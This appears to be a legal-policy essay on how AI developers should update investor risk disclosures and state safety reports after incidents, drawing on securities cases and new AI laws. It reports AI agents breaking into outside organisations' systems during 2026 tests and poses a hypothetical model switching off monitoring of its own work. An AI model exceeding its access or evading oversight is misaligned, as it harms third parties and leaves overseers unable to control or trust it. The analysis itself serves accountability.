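In March 2018 Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had let outside developers collect private profile data since 2015. Google kept just two weeks of the relevant logs, so it could only estimate that the flaw had exposed hundreds of thousands of users. Facebook was then in the middle of its own privacy scandal. Google's legal and policy staff predicted in a memo that disclosure would bring "immediate regulatory interest" and almost guarantee that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have to testify before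 Congress, and senior executives decided not to disclose the flaw.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in its 2017 annual report that concerns about its privacy practices "could damage our reputation". In its quarterly reports of April and July 2018, it referred investors to those warnings and wrote that there had been "no material changes to our risk factors". The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw in October, and Alphabet's shares fell about 6% in three days.

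The Ninth Circuit held that a warning about what "could" or "may" occur can mislead a reasonable investor when the company knows it has already occurred. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the flaw before filing either report. The judges rejected this argument because Google's business depended on trust, and the repair did not undo three years of exposure or resolve doubts about the rest of its security. In the memo, the staff had also described other weaknesses. Alphabet settled the case for $350 million in 2024.

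AI developers will be tempted to use the same defence. When a model gets out of a test environment, engineers may close the gap within days, and managers may feel that the matter is over. Investors may still want to know that a safeguard failed, how long it went unnoticed, and whether similar gaps remain.

### Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's case went further, because the company could say that the incident had not yet hurt its business. According to the Ninth Circuit's 2023 decision in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, about 250,000 people took a personality quiz on Facebook. The quiz's creator used it to collect data on more than 30 million users, most of whom had not consented, and shared the data with Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In December 2015, a Facebook executive told the firm that it had broken Facebook's rules. In 2016, the firm's chief executive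 refused to certify that it had deleted all the data.

In February 2017, Facebook wrote in its annual report that a failure to prevent improper access to user data "could result in the loss or misuse of such data", which could harm its business and reputation. When newspapers reported the full story in March 2018, Facebook lost more than $100 billion of market value in a week.

One of the three judges, Patrick Bumatay, dissented on this point. He thought Facebook had warned of harm to its business, and the investors had not shown that the company knew of any such harm in February 2017. The majority answered that the misuse of data had already happened, so Facebook could not present it as purely hypothetical, even if nobody yet knew how much it would harm the business. An AI near miss, such as a model entering an outside organisation's system without doing damage, may have cost shareholders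 nothing, but under this decision the developer can't safely keep writing that such a thing "could" happen.

Facebook had admitted elsewhere in the report that hacking had occurred on its systems and would occur again. This admission did not help Facebook, because it was too general for investors to learn of this misuse from it. Newspaper articles from 2015 and 2016 did not help either, because Facebook had told reporters only that it was investigating.

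However, an incident makes a warning misleading only if it is the kind of event the warning described. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the claim over a separate warning that the public might not find Facebook's products "useful, reliable, and trustworthy", because the investors did not allege that this had happened. By the same reasoning, if a model breaks into a system during a test, that makes "our models could access systems without permission" misleading, but not "AI could threaten humanity". A developer that describes both dangers in one long sentence will find it harder to tell which part is out of date.

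The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard arguments on 6 November 2024. Sixteen days later, in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), it dismissed the appeal in one sentence without ruling on the merits. In February 2026, the trial judge in the Northern District of California let the claims over the initial misuse of data go forward in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026). Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk factors buried in a long filing drafted by lawyers. The judge answered that the whole purpose of these filings is to inform the market. That reasoning could also apply to a prospectus with 93 pages of risk factors.

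### Other courts and later decisions

Facebook's petition, as summarised by the Supreme Court, divided the appeals courts into three groups. The Sixth Circuit did not require companies to disclose that a risk had already materialised. Six other circuits, including the Second, required disclosure if the company knew that the event would harm its business. The Ninth Circuit required it even without a known threat to the business. Facebook had an interest in making the Ninth Circuit look extreme, and the Sixth Circuit's decision was unpublished, so the courts may not divide so neatly.

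The Second Circuit considered a warning about the consequences of misjudging demand, which the exercise-bike maker Peloton repeated in 2021. According to Mondaq's *Potential Liability for Failure to Update Hypothetical Risk Factor Disclosure*, the court accepted the warning as it stood in May but found the same wording potentially misleading by late August, when those consequences had already disrupted the business.

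In May 2026 the Second Circuit was more lenient towards the clothing company Gap. According to National Law Review's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Securities Fraud Complaint Challenging Company’s Risk Disclosures* (2026), the ruling lets a company repeat generic warnings after a risk has materialised, unless it told investors that the risk was merely hypothetical. A developer that relied on this would have to keep its warnings vague, which would leave investors less informed.

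The Ninth Circuit has ruled for investors in one case about risk warnings this year and against them in another. In February it held that the toy maker Funko could not use the safe harbour for forward-looking statements if its warnings about managing inventory concealed that it had already failed to manage it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) predicted that the decision would be controversial because it treats a warning about the future as a statement about the present. Alston & Bird (2026) report that in July the court dismissed a case against the solar company SunPower because the investors had not plausibly alleged that it knew about a product defect when it issued its warnings.

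These suits are still hard to win. Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* quotes a New York judge who said in 2024 that decisions upholding fraud claims over the text of a risk warning are "relatively uncommon". But California developers should expect investors to sue them in California, so it makes sense for them to follow the Ninth Circuit's rule.

After the Alphabet decision, Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* suggested that companies add a disclaimer that warning of a risk does not imply it has yet to materialise. This is easy to add, but it gives investors almost no information, and I doubt it would protect a company that knew of a specific serious incident. The article also suggested that companies avoid writing "no material changes" after a disclosed risk has materialised, which is much better advice.

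### BP and Vale

Oil and mining companies have faced investors and regulators after disasters they had considered unlikely. In its 2009 exploration plan for the Macondo well, BP called an accidental oil spill unlikely. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired to drill the well, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, oil flowed for 87 days, and BP's American shares fell from about $60 to about $27 in ten weeks.

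People who had bought shares before the spill sued over BP's statements about safety. Among other things, they alleged that BP had said a new safety management system covered all its operations, although it did not cover contractor-owned rigs such as the Deepwater Horizon. A federal judge in Texas let some of the claims continue but refused to let these investors sue together as a class, and the Fifth Circuit agreed with him in 2015. The investors wanted compensation for the whole fall in the share price, on the theory that BP had hidden how large the risk was. The court objected that some of them might have bought the shares anyway if they had known the true risk.

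Suppose a share is worth $60 without a disaster and $30 with one, and the company implies that the chance of disaster is 1% when it is really 2%. Buyers then pay $59.70 for a share worth $59.40, so they overpay by 30 cents. After the disaster, they have lost about $30, or about a hundred times as much. If damages cover only the overpayment, investors who can prove that the company understated a small probability still have a weak basis for a large claim.

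The SEC had more success challenging what BP wrote after the explosion. In three reports to the SEC in late April and early May 2010, BP estimated the flow at up to 5,000 barrels of oil a day, although its internal data included possible rates as high as 146,000. A government team later put the flow at between 52,700 and 62,200 barrels a day, but BP never corrected its reports. In November 2012, BP agreed to pay a $525 million penalty. It also paid $175 million in 2016 to settle with investors who had bought its securities during the first weeks of the spill.

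BP's figure of 5,000 barrels a day was an estimate, and nobody knew the true figure at the time. BP's mistake was to publish only that low figure while holding internal estimates up to 29 times higher. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it published the product team's 0.1% estimate and left out the outside expert's 10%. The cases differ because engineers could measure the oil already flowing, but nobody can measure the chance of an attack that hasn't happened.

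Vale, a Brazilian mining company, stored waste behind a dam near the town of Brumadinho. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. Reuters reported the following month that an internal Vale document from October 2018 had put the dam's annual chance of failure at 1 in 5,000, twice the company's own limit.

Brazilian dams need regular declarations from auditors that they are stable. In April 2022, the SEC sued Vale, alleging that it had obtained these declarations improperly by using unreliable laboratory data, concealing information from its auditors and removing auditors who stood in the way. Vale had then told investors that all its dams were certified as stable and that it followed the “strictest international practices”. In March 2023, it agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the case.

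In both cases, the SEC alleged deception about facts, not the omission of a probability of disaster. Both cases settled, so they don't establish that a company can always leave the probability out. But investors might well have found a probability of 1 in 5,000 reassuring, and they would have learned more from how Vale obtained its declarations. An AI developer could mislead investors in the same way by writing "we test every model in a secure environment" after a model has escaped from one.

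### The AI incidents of 2026

Several developers had to write exactly this kind of disclosure in 2026, after models under test reached systems that belonged to other organisations. The main cases were:

| What happened | When the developer learned of it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents had done it |
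| Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in tests dating back to April | July, after the Hugging Face attack prompted a search | 30 July |
| An Anthropic model did the same to a fourth organisation in January | August | September |
| OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health data portal in June | Unclear | September, when Australia's prime minister described it at the United Nations |

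Hindustan Times reported that Google and Meta also disclosed cases. It cited a Reuters count of more than 15 incidents related to OpenAI that became public within two months, some through outside researchers. The incidents varied in seriousness. In one, agents read public information on the SEC and Census Bureau websites, and OpenAI found no evidence of a security breach.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the incidents in the first three rows within weeks at most of learning about them, but took much longer to find them. Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months, and the company's first search missed it.

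This delay has different consequences under the two main laws. Under Rule 10b-5, the SunPower decision protects a company that did not know a risk had materialised, so a developer that never searches its records is less likely to be liable. This creates an unfortunate incentive not to search, although recklessness can still create liability. Section 11 is stricter, because the company is liable for a material error in its registration statement even if it was honest and careful. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates in Part Dismissal of Proposed Securities Class Action* describes a Section 11 suit in which investors argued that the risks in a financial-technology company's offering documents had already materialised. A thorough search is therefore most valuable just before an offering, and Anthropic's second, much larger search was useful to its lawyers as well as its safety staff.

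Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed when these incidents happened, so neither had published risk factors to correct. Anthropic could include its incidents in the prospectus it was drafting. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic cites the recent cybersecurity incidents in the October filing as an example of how AI that acts on its own can lead to unintended results. This makes it hard for investors to claim that Anthropic presented the danger as hypothetical. In the Alphabet decision, the judges contrasted Alphabet with Tesla, which had won an earlier case partly because it acknowledged that it was already having the kind of trouble it warned about.

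Still, a brief reference to "incidents" leaves out much of what an investor could use. This invented version relies only on facts that Anthropic has made public:

> Our models have gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. We know of four cases in 2026, all during tests. We did not notice any of them when they happened, and our first search missed one. We have since searched far more of our records and found nothing else as serious, but we cannot be sure we have found every case. A model could do the same again, in a test or while working for a customer, and cause much greater harm.

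"Could" appears only in the last sentence, for something that has not yet happened. Investors also learn from the passage that Anthropic's ability to detect incidents is limited, which probably matters more to them than the exact number of cases.

### Deciding when to rewrite

After every serious incident, a developer should reread its warnings and rewrite any that describe what happened as a mere possibility, even if nobody was hurt and the problem is fixed. It should also correct any factual statement about its safeguards that the incident disproves, and any earlier count of incidents that it finds was too low. Another company's incident can also make a warning out of date. If a developer has warned that an accident anywhere in the industry could lead to new regulation, it has to revise that warning once the regulation arrives.

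Most incidents will not meet any of these conditions. A developer that has already described four break-ins probably doesn't need to rewrite the passage for a fifth minor one, but it should if break-ins become much more frequent or start to happen outside tests.

An incident can also change the estimated probability of something worse. For example, the developer's three advisers who disagreed about a large attack on banks and hospitals differed mainly on how often criminals would get past the model's safeguards. The product team estimated once a century, the security team once a decade, and the outside expert every year. All three thought that four out of five attacks that got past the safeguards would fail, and that half of the rest would cost the developer about $300 billion. The yearly probability of a near miss, in which criminals get past the safeguards but the attack fails, is therefore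 0.8%, 8% or 80%, depending on who is right.

Suppose the managers mostly trusted the product team, and then a near miss happens. Under Bayes' rule, they would multiply their confidence in each adviser by the probability that adviser gave to a near miss, then scale the results to add up to 100%.

| Adviser, and estimated chance of a $300 billion loss per year | Confidence before | Chance of a near miss per year | Confidence after |
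|---|---|---|---|
| Product team: 0.1% | 80% | 0.8% | 11% |
| Security team: 1% | 15% | 8% | 21% |
| Outside expert: 10% | 5% | 80% | 68% |

When the managers weight each estimate by their confidence in it, the chance of a $300 billion loss rises from about 0.7% to about 7% a year, and from about 5% to about 47% over ten years. One failed attack raised the yearly estimate roughly tenfold because the adviser the managers trusted most had considered such an attack very unlikely. If everyone had expected a near miss that year, the attack would have changed the estimates very little.

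If the developer then improves its safeguards, the future risk may be lower than 7%, but the managers need evidence that the improvements work before they lower the estimate. They should be especially cautious about relying on the product team's assurances. A year without a near miss would be evidence of lower risk, but only if the developer would have noticed one.

Which filing the developer should correct depends on when it learns of the incident. Before an offering, it amends the registration statement, and it has to keep checking the statement until it takes effect, because Section 11 liability depends on whether the statement was false or misleading at that moment. If the developer is still selling shares under the prospectus after that, it can file a supplement. Once it is listed, the correction normally goes into the risk factors of the next quarterly or annual report. The developer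 should consider everything it knows on the day it files, including events after the quarter ended. Alphabet's April 2018 report covered the quarter ending in March, but the memo that made it misleading dated from around April.

Revising the risk factor may not be enough. A loss with a 7% chance of happening each year would be harder to call remote, so managers should reconsider whether to discuss it in MD&A. They should also check whether the near miss has led to cancelled orders or legal claims that belong in MD&A or the accounts.

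A developer that learns of a serious incident just after filing a quarterly report could wait about three months for the next one. It can usually stay silent in the meantime, but it can't tell customers or reporters that its models have never left a test environment if one has. Before it sells more shares or its executives sell theirs, it should disclose any material incident. It can do this with a voluntary Form 8-K, then add the same facts to the risk factors in its next report.

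## Reporting the same risk under AI safety laws

A developer that rewrites its risk factors after an incident may also have to report the incident to state officials, sometimes within 72 hours. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to report catastrophic risks to the public and the state, and the European Union has a code of practice with a similar purpose. The safety reports and the prospectus describe the same models, but their rules cover different harms, so a sentence that is accurate in one document can be misleading in another.

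### California's SB 53

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

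- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An accident that seriously injured 51 people could qualify, so the threshold is far below the disasters in most published estimates. But the list of causes is narrow. Criminals might, for example, use the hypothetical developer's model to attack banks and hospitals. The attack clearly fits the definition if they leave the model to work alone, but it may not if they direct it step by step, because humans are then overseeing the model and the clause on expert help covers only weapons. California's attorney general could reply that a model that ignores its safeguards has evaded its developer's control.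 If that argument failed, SB 53 might not require the developer to assess the largest risk in its prospectus.

Lost share value doesn't count as property damage under SB 53. If the attack did $5 trillion of damage to other people and cost the developer's shareholders $300 billion, only the $5 trillion would count under SB 53, and only the $300 billion would count under securities law.

The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators and protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must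 also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

Large developers must separately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Investors could be very interested in them, because some of the dangers in Anthropic's prospectus, such as models passing flaws on to their successors, could arise before a model's release.

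A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most qualifying incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after somebody steals a model or a developer loses control of one. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 therefore probably didn't qualify, unless its models had also deceived the company. Investors could still have sued over a prospectus that presented such break-ins as hypothetical.

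SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so on its face it covers a prospectus, an interview or a sales pitch. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law. This standard is less strict than Section 11 but stricter than Rule 10b-5.

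Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. That is less than a millionth of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. By comparison, Alphabet paid $350 million to settle with its shareholders over the Google+ flaw. A developer will probably pay more in shareholder suits that use its safety reports as evidence than in penalties.

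### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some later summaries don't match the amended text. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same thresholds as California, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion.

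The main difference is speed, as a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can share them, along with the confidential summaries of internal risks, with other government bodies, and nothing in the text excludes the SEC. It can also write rules that require developers to report or publish more. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

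Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and New York's 72-hour limit, and its penalties are similar. Its main addition is an annual independent audit from January 2028. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and lets the auditor see unredacted documents. Levi and colleagues confirm that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

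The audit examines whether the developer has followed the law and has adequate internal controls, not whether its risk estimate is right. A developer could therefore pass by following a framework that underestimates the danger. But in the earlier text, the auditor also checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that literally would have to compare the developer's prospectus with its confidential assessments and describe any material violation in the report.

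Shareholders can't sue under these laws. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets only its attorney general seek penalties but doesn't bar private lawsuits as explicitly. Investors would have to sue under securities law and use the safety reports as evidence. All three state laws add to a company's other legal duties, so a developer can't defend an incomplete prospectus by pointing out that it told the state everything.

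### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses likelihood more directly. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, its drafting chairs describe it as a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's obligations for the most advanced models. Under the Code, a developer identifies its model's systemic risks, roughly those of large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. It then develops scenarios, gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates each risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this means assessing both probability and severity. The Code accepts verbal ratings such as "moderate" as well as numbers, so a developer can comply without giving a percentage.

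Developers also sort at least some systemic risks into tiers and must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must include their assumptions and uncertainties. If outsiders could see the estimate, they could check it within a few years. They could also usefully compare it with Anthropic's warning to investors that the company might soon cross its own threshold for accelerated AI research.

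Developers give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Near misses matter more under the Code than under the state laws. A developer must reassess its framework if a near miss involving its own or a similar model suggests that one of its models may pose an unacceptable risk.

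### Federal proposals

Congress could still displace the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump issued an executive order that December calling for a national framework. But Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state laws would still take a bipartisan compromise.

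The most detailed attempt at a federal AI law is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that a House Republican and a House Democrat released on 4 June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most.

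The draft would replace the state duties with broadly similar federal ones, including a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It would also go further than Illinois's audit by requiring licensed outside reviewers to judge every six months whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for these risks, but thought its ban on state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

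A discussion draft has no legal force, so developers should prepare for the January deadlines. The draft is aimed at state laws, so even if Congress passed it, developers would still have duties to investors, and investors could still use as evidence any safety reports that developers had already filed.

### The duties compared

None of the American laws requires a numerical probability of catastrophe.

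| Law | Audience | What triggers a report | Harm that counts | What stays confidential | Must the company give a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Investors | An offering, then annual and quarterly reports | Losses to the company and its shareholders | Internal estimates, unless leaving them out makes the filing misleading | No |
| SB 53 (California) | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | A new model, each quarter of internal use, or an incident (15 days) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, but not lost share value | Internal-use summaries, incident reports and redacted passages | No |
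| RAISE Act (New York) | The public and the Department of Financial Services | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents | As in California | As in California | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The public, the state emergency agency and the attorney general | As in New York, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus the unredacted audit report | No |
| EU Code | The AI Office, with summaries for the public where necessary | A new model, a serious incident, or a yearly review of the framework | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | The full framework and risk assessments | No, but it must assess probability, at least in words |

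A company can therefore meet the requirements in every row without ever quantifying its risks, but once it has made an estimate, it has to keep all these documents consistent with that estimate.

### When the documents disagree

In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn that a company can face claims under both AI laws and securities law if its safety reports and public statements diverge. Their main example is Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it had to tell regulators what had happened. The full account became public only after California suspended Cruise's permit.

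Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan let key claims continue. The judge found the gaps between the regulatory record and Cruise's public statements large enough to support allegations that the statements were false and that the company had the necessary intent. The case had not reached trial, so the judge did not decide whether Cruise had committed fraud.

The judge also ruled that investors could not sue over the description of the cars as "fully driverless", which reasonable people would take to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. The claim over "Level 4 autonomy" could proceed because a court can test that term against its published engineering definition.

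"Catastrophic risk" now has a legal definition too, in SB 53. If a developer writes "we found no catastrophic risk in our models", most investors would think it had found no chance of a disaster. Under SB 53, the statement could just mean that the chance was too small to be "material". SB 53 doesn't define "material", but the word can hardly mean "important to investors", because lost share value doesn't count under the law.

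If a prospectus describes a risk more mildly than the safety report does, shareholders can cite the report to argue that the company knew better, and California's attorney general could sue over the prospectus. If the safety report is milder, it may break SB 53, but shareholders have less to complain about because they read the more serious version. Companies may be more tempted to understate the risk in the safety report. Lawyers drafting a prospectus have a reason to describe dangers fully, since warnings help defend against lawsuits, while staff writing to a regulator may worry that an alarming report will delay a release.

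A developer may describe the risk most reassuringly to its customers. Suppose a salesperson tells a hospital that criminals cannot use the developer's model for cyberattacks, although the company's safety report describes a test in which the model broke into a replica of a bank's network. The hospital could sue for misrepresentation if it relied on that claim and lost money. Shareholders could also quote the claim if executives had repeated it to them.

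### A real conflict and an apparent one

Suppose that on 30 September the AI developer writes in its confidential summary for California: "In August, one of our models twice switched off the monitoring of its own work. We have not yet fixed the cause." Its registration takes effect on 20 October, with a prospectus that says: "Our monitoring covers all internal use of our models."

These statements conflict because they describe the same monitoring over the same period, and "all" allows no exceptions. Buyers could sue under Section 11. They could also sue under Rule 10b-5, using the date of the summary to show that the developer knew about the failure. The attorney general could argue that the prospectus misled people about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, and the developer would struggle to claim good faith three weeks after telling the state the opposite. It could have avoided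 these claims by writing in the prospectus that its monitoring had failed twice and that it had not yet fixed the cause.

Suppose that the developer's public report on a new model rates the catastrophic risk as "very low", while its prospectus presents a large AI-enabled attack as one of the main dangers to the company. Both statements could follow from the security team's estimate that an attack has a 1% chance of happening each year, but journalists might still accuse the developer of telling regulators one thing and investors another.

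Suppose the new model will be on sale for six months and account for 40% of the risk during that time. Suppose also that in half of the possible attacks, criminals would direct the model too closely for the attack to meet SB 53's definition. The chance that this model causes a catastrophe that counts under SB 53 is then 1% × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1%. An investor who holds the shares for ten years faces about a 10% chance of an attack involving any of the developer's models. The figures in the two documents differ a hundredfold, although both follow from the same estimate of the risk.

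The two reports would really conflict if the developer had used the product team's 0.1% a year for the state and the outside expert's 10% for investors. To prevent a false alarm, the developer could add a sentence to the safety report saying which model, period and kinds of harm the rating covers.

### Checks before filing

Pao and colleagues recommend that staff responsible for AI compliance, securities filings and public communications work together to review statements about AI. The staff should give each term the same meaning in every document and record the factual basis for a claim before making it. They should also look for words like "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general reassurance into a testable claim.

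For catastrophic risk, the reviewers could list every statement about a danger or safeguard, with the models, period and type of harm it covers, the evidence for it, and each document where it appears. They would then check whether all the statements are consistent with one set of beliefs. If two documents contradict each other, at least one has to change. At least one reviewer needs access to the confidential assessments, because comparing only the public documents would have missed the monitoring failure.

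AI safety laws and securities law also set different deadlines. Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident eight days before its registration statement takes effect. California would let it report the incident as late as a week after the offering. But if the incident is material, the developer has to correct the registration statement before then or delay the sale. After listing, the report New York requires within 72 hours would show when the developer had reason to believe that an incident had happened. If the developer then filed a quarterly report stating "no material changes" to its risk factors, investors could make much the same argument they made against Alphabet.

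Directors should also read what safety staff have reported internally. SB 53 requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, and to share the reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. Directors who received such a report would find it hard to claim later that they had no reason to doubt the prospectus. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report to a federal authority, which would include the SEC, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. A misleading passage in a prospectus about catastrophic risk could be such a breach.

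### Confidential assessments during an offering

The confidentiality rules in SB 53 restrict what the state can release, but the law doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own internal-use summary or showing it to the directors and banks that have to investigate before an offering. The exemption from public-records requests also doesn't generally stop a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy in a lawsuit.

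SB 53 lets a developer remove information from its public reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, even if investors would want it. A developer could therefore lawfully redact the most important fact in a report. Suppose a redacted passage describes how an outside evaluator got past the safeguards against biological weapons in a fifth of its attempts. Publishing the method would be dangerous, but the developer could tell investors the success rate, explain why it is withholding the method, and say whether it has fixed the problem.

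Sometimes even revealing that a weakness exists would help attackers find it. The developer could then remove every claim about its safeguards that the weakness makes misleading, but this would not be enough if the SEC required the prospectus to disclose the weakness as a material risk. Fixing the weakness before selling shares would be safest, although managers would be reluctant to delay an offering worth tens of billions of dollars.

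Investors can at least see that something is missing, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it safely can. The developer must also keep the original for five years, which is longer than the three-year limit on Section 11 suits. But investors may not be able to tell from the description whether the missing evidence supports the company's conclusion. METR's heavily redacted study of AI research at Anthropic, published in the same month as the offering, had this problem. The banks selling the shares could ask to see such evidence, but ordinary buyers had to decide without it.

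## Whether companies should publish a probability

American securities and AI safety laws neither require nor forbid a developer to publish the probability of a catastrophe, so a developer that has an estimate must decide whether to publish it. The main argument for publishing is that readers learn very little from a warning without a number. The arguments against are that the estimate may be unreliable and that companies may avoid estimating the risk if they have to publish the result.

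### What a number adds

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote in a report that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office that wrote the report, what the phrase meant. Kent had in mind a chance of about 65%, much higher than the official had assumed. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

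Official definitions of terms like "very unlikely" are of limited help. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely" as a chance of less than 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that even people who could consult the IPCC's definitions interpreted its terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. The IPCC's scale is also too coarse for rare disasters. The hypothetical developer's advisers put the annual chance of a large attack on banks and hospitals at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and "very unlikely" would describe all three reasonably well.

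Replacing a probability with words can also discard useful information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to a few categories like those intelligence agencies use. The forecasts became less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. This is weaker evidence about very small probabilities, because the usual measure of accuracy, the Brier score, hardly distinguishes between them. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, so if no attack happens in a year, a forecast that gave an attack a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one that gave it a 0.1% chance gets 0.000001.

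How much a published probability would tell readers about insiders' beliefs depends on the risk. Amodei and Hubinger have already given their estimates of an AI catastrophe in public, so printing them in a prospectus would mostly help investors who hadn't seen them. But outsiders have no other source for the security team's estimate of the probability of an attack using the developer's own models.

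Publishing probabilities makes companies easier to compare only if the companies answer the same question. Suppose developer A reports a 1% annual chance of an incident that does more than $1 billion of damage, while developer B reports a 3% chance over five years of one that does more than $100 million. B looks three times as dangerous, but it is safer by these figures, because 3% over five years is about 0.6% a year, and that includes smaller incidents. A regulator could solve this by setting one question for all developers. It would be harder to stop readers from penalising a developer that reported a higher number only because it had searched more thoroughly for risks.

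Readers could also compare a published number with a company's later conduct. If the developer reported 1% one year and 0.3% the next, after cutting its security team and running no new tests, investors could ask what had changed. Nobody can check a single company's 1%, but readers could check many such estimates together, though not estimates of human extinction. If ten developers each reported 1% a year for ten years and were right, they should expect about one attack between them, compared with about ten if the true figure was 10%. A tenfold underestimate would therefore probably become obvious, as long as the attacks were separate events and the developers used the same definition.

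### Do investors use risk factors?

The evidence on ordinary risk factors is mixed. John Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them and that share prices reflected what they wrote. But when Yang Bao and Anindya Datta sorted risk factors into 30 types, 22 had no detectable effect on how risky investors thought the company was. Ole-Kristian Hope and colleagues found that the market reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors contained more specific details, such as names, dates and amounts.

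Investors can also miss important changes. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found that companies that substantially reworded their reports tended to have worse returns in the following months, and that changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Yet prices hardly moved when the reports came out. A change in a published probability from 1% to 3% would be much harder to miss than a reworded paragraph in a 93-page report. This is an inference, because companies almost never publish probabilities of catastrophe for researchers to study.

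### False precision, anchoring and silence

A precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. Giving a range is more honest, and it may not reduce trust in the company much. In experiments by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, adding a numerical range to facts such as unemployment figures reduced people's trust only slightly, while describing the uncertainty in words reduced it more. Those ranges were fairly narrow, however. Someone who read that the chance of an attack was between 0.1% and 10% might correctly conclude that the developer didn't know much about it.

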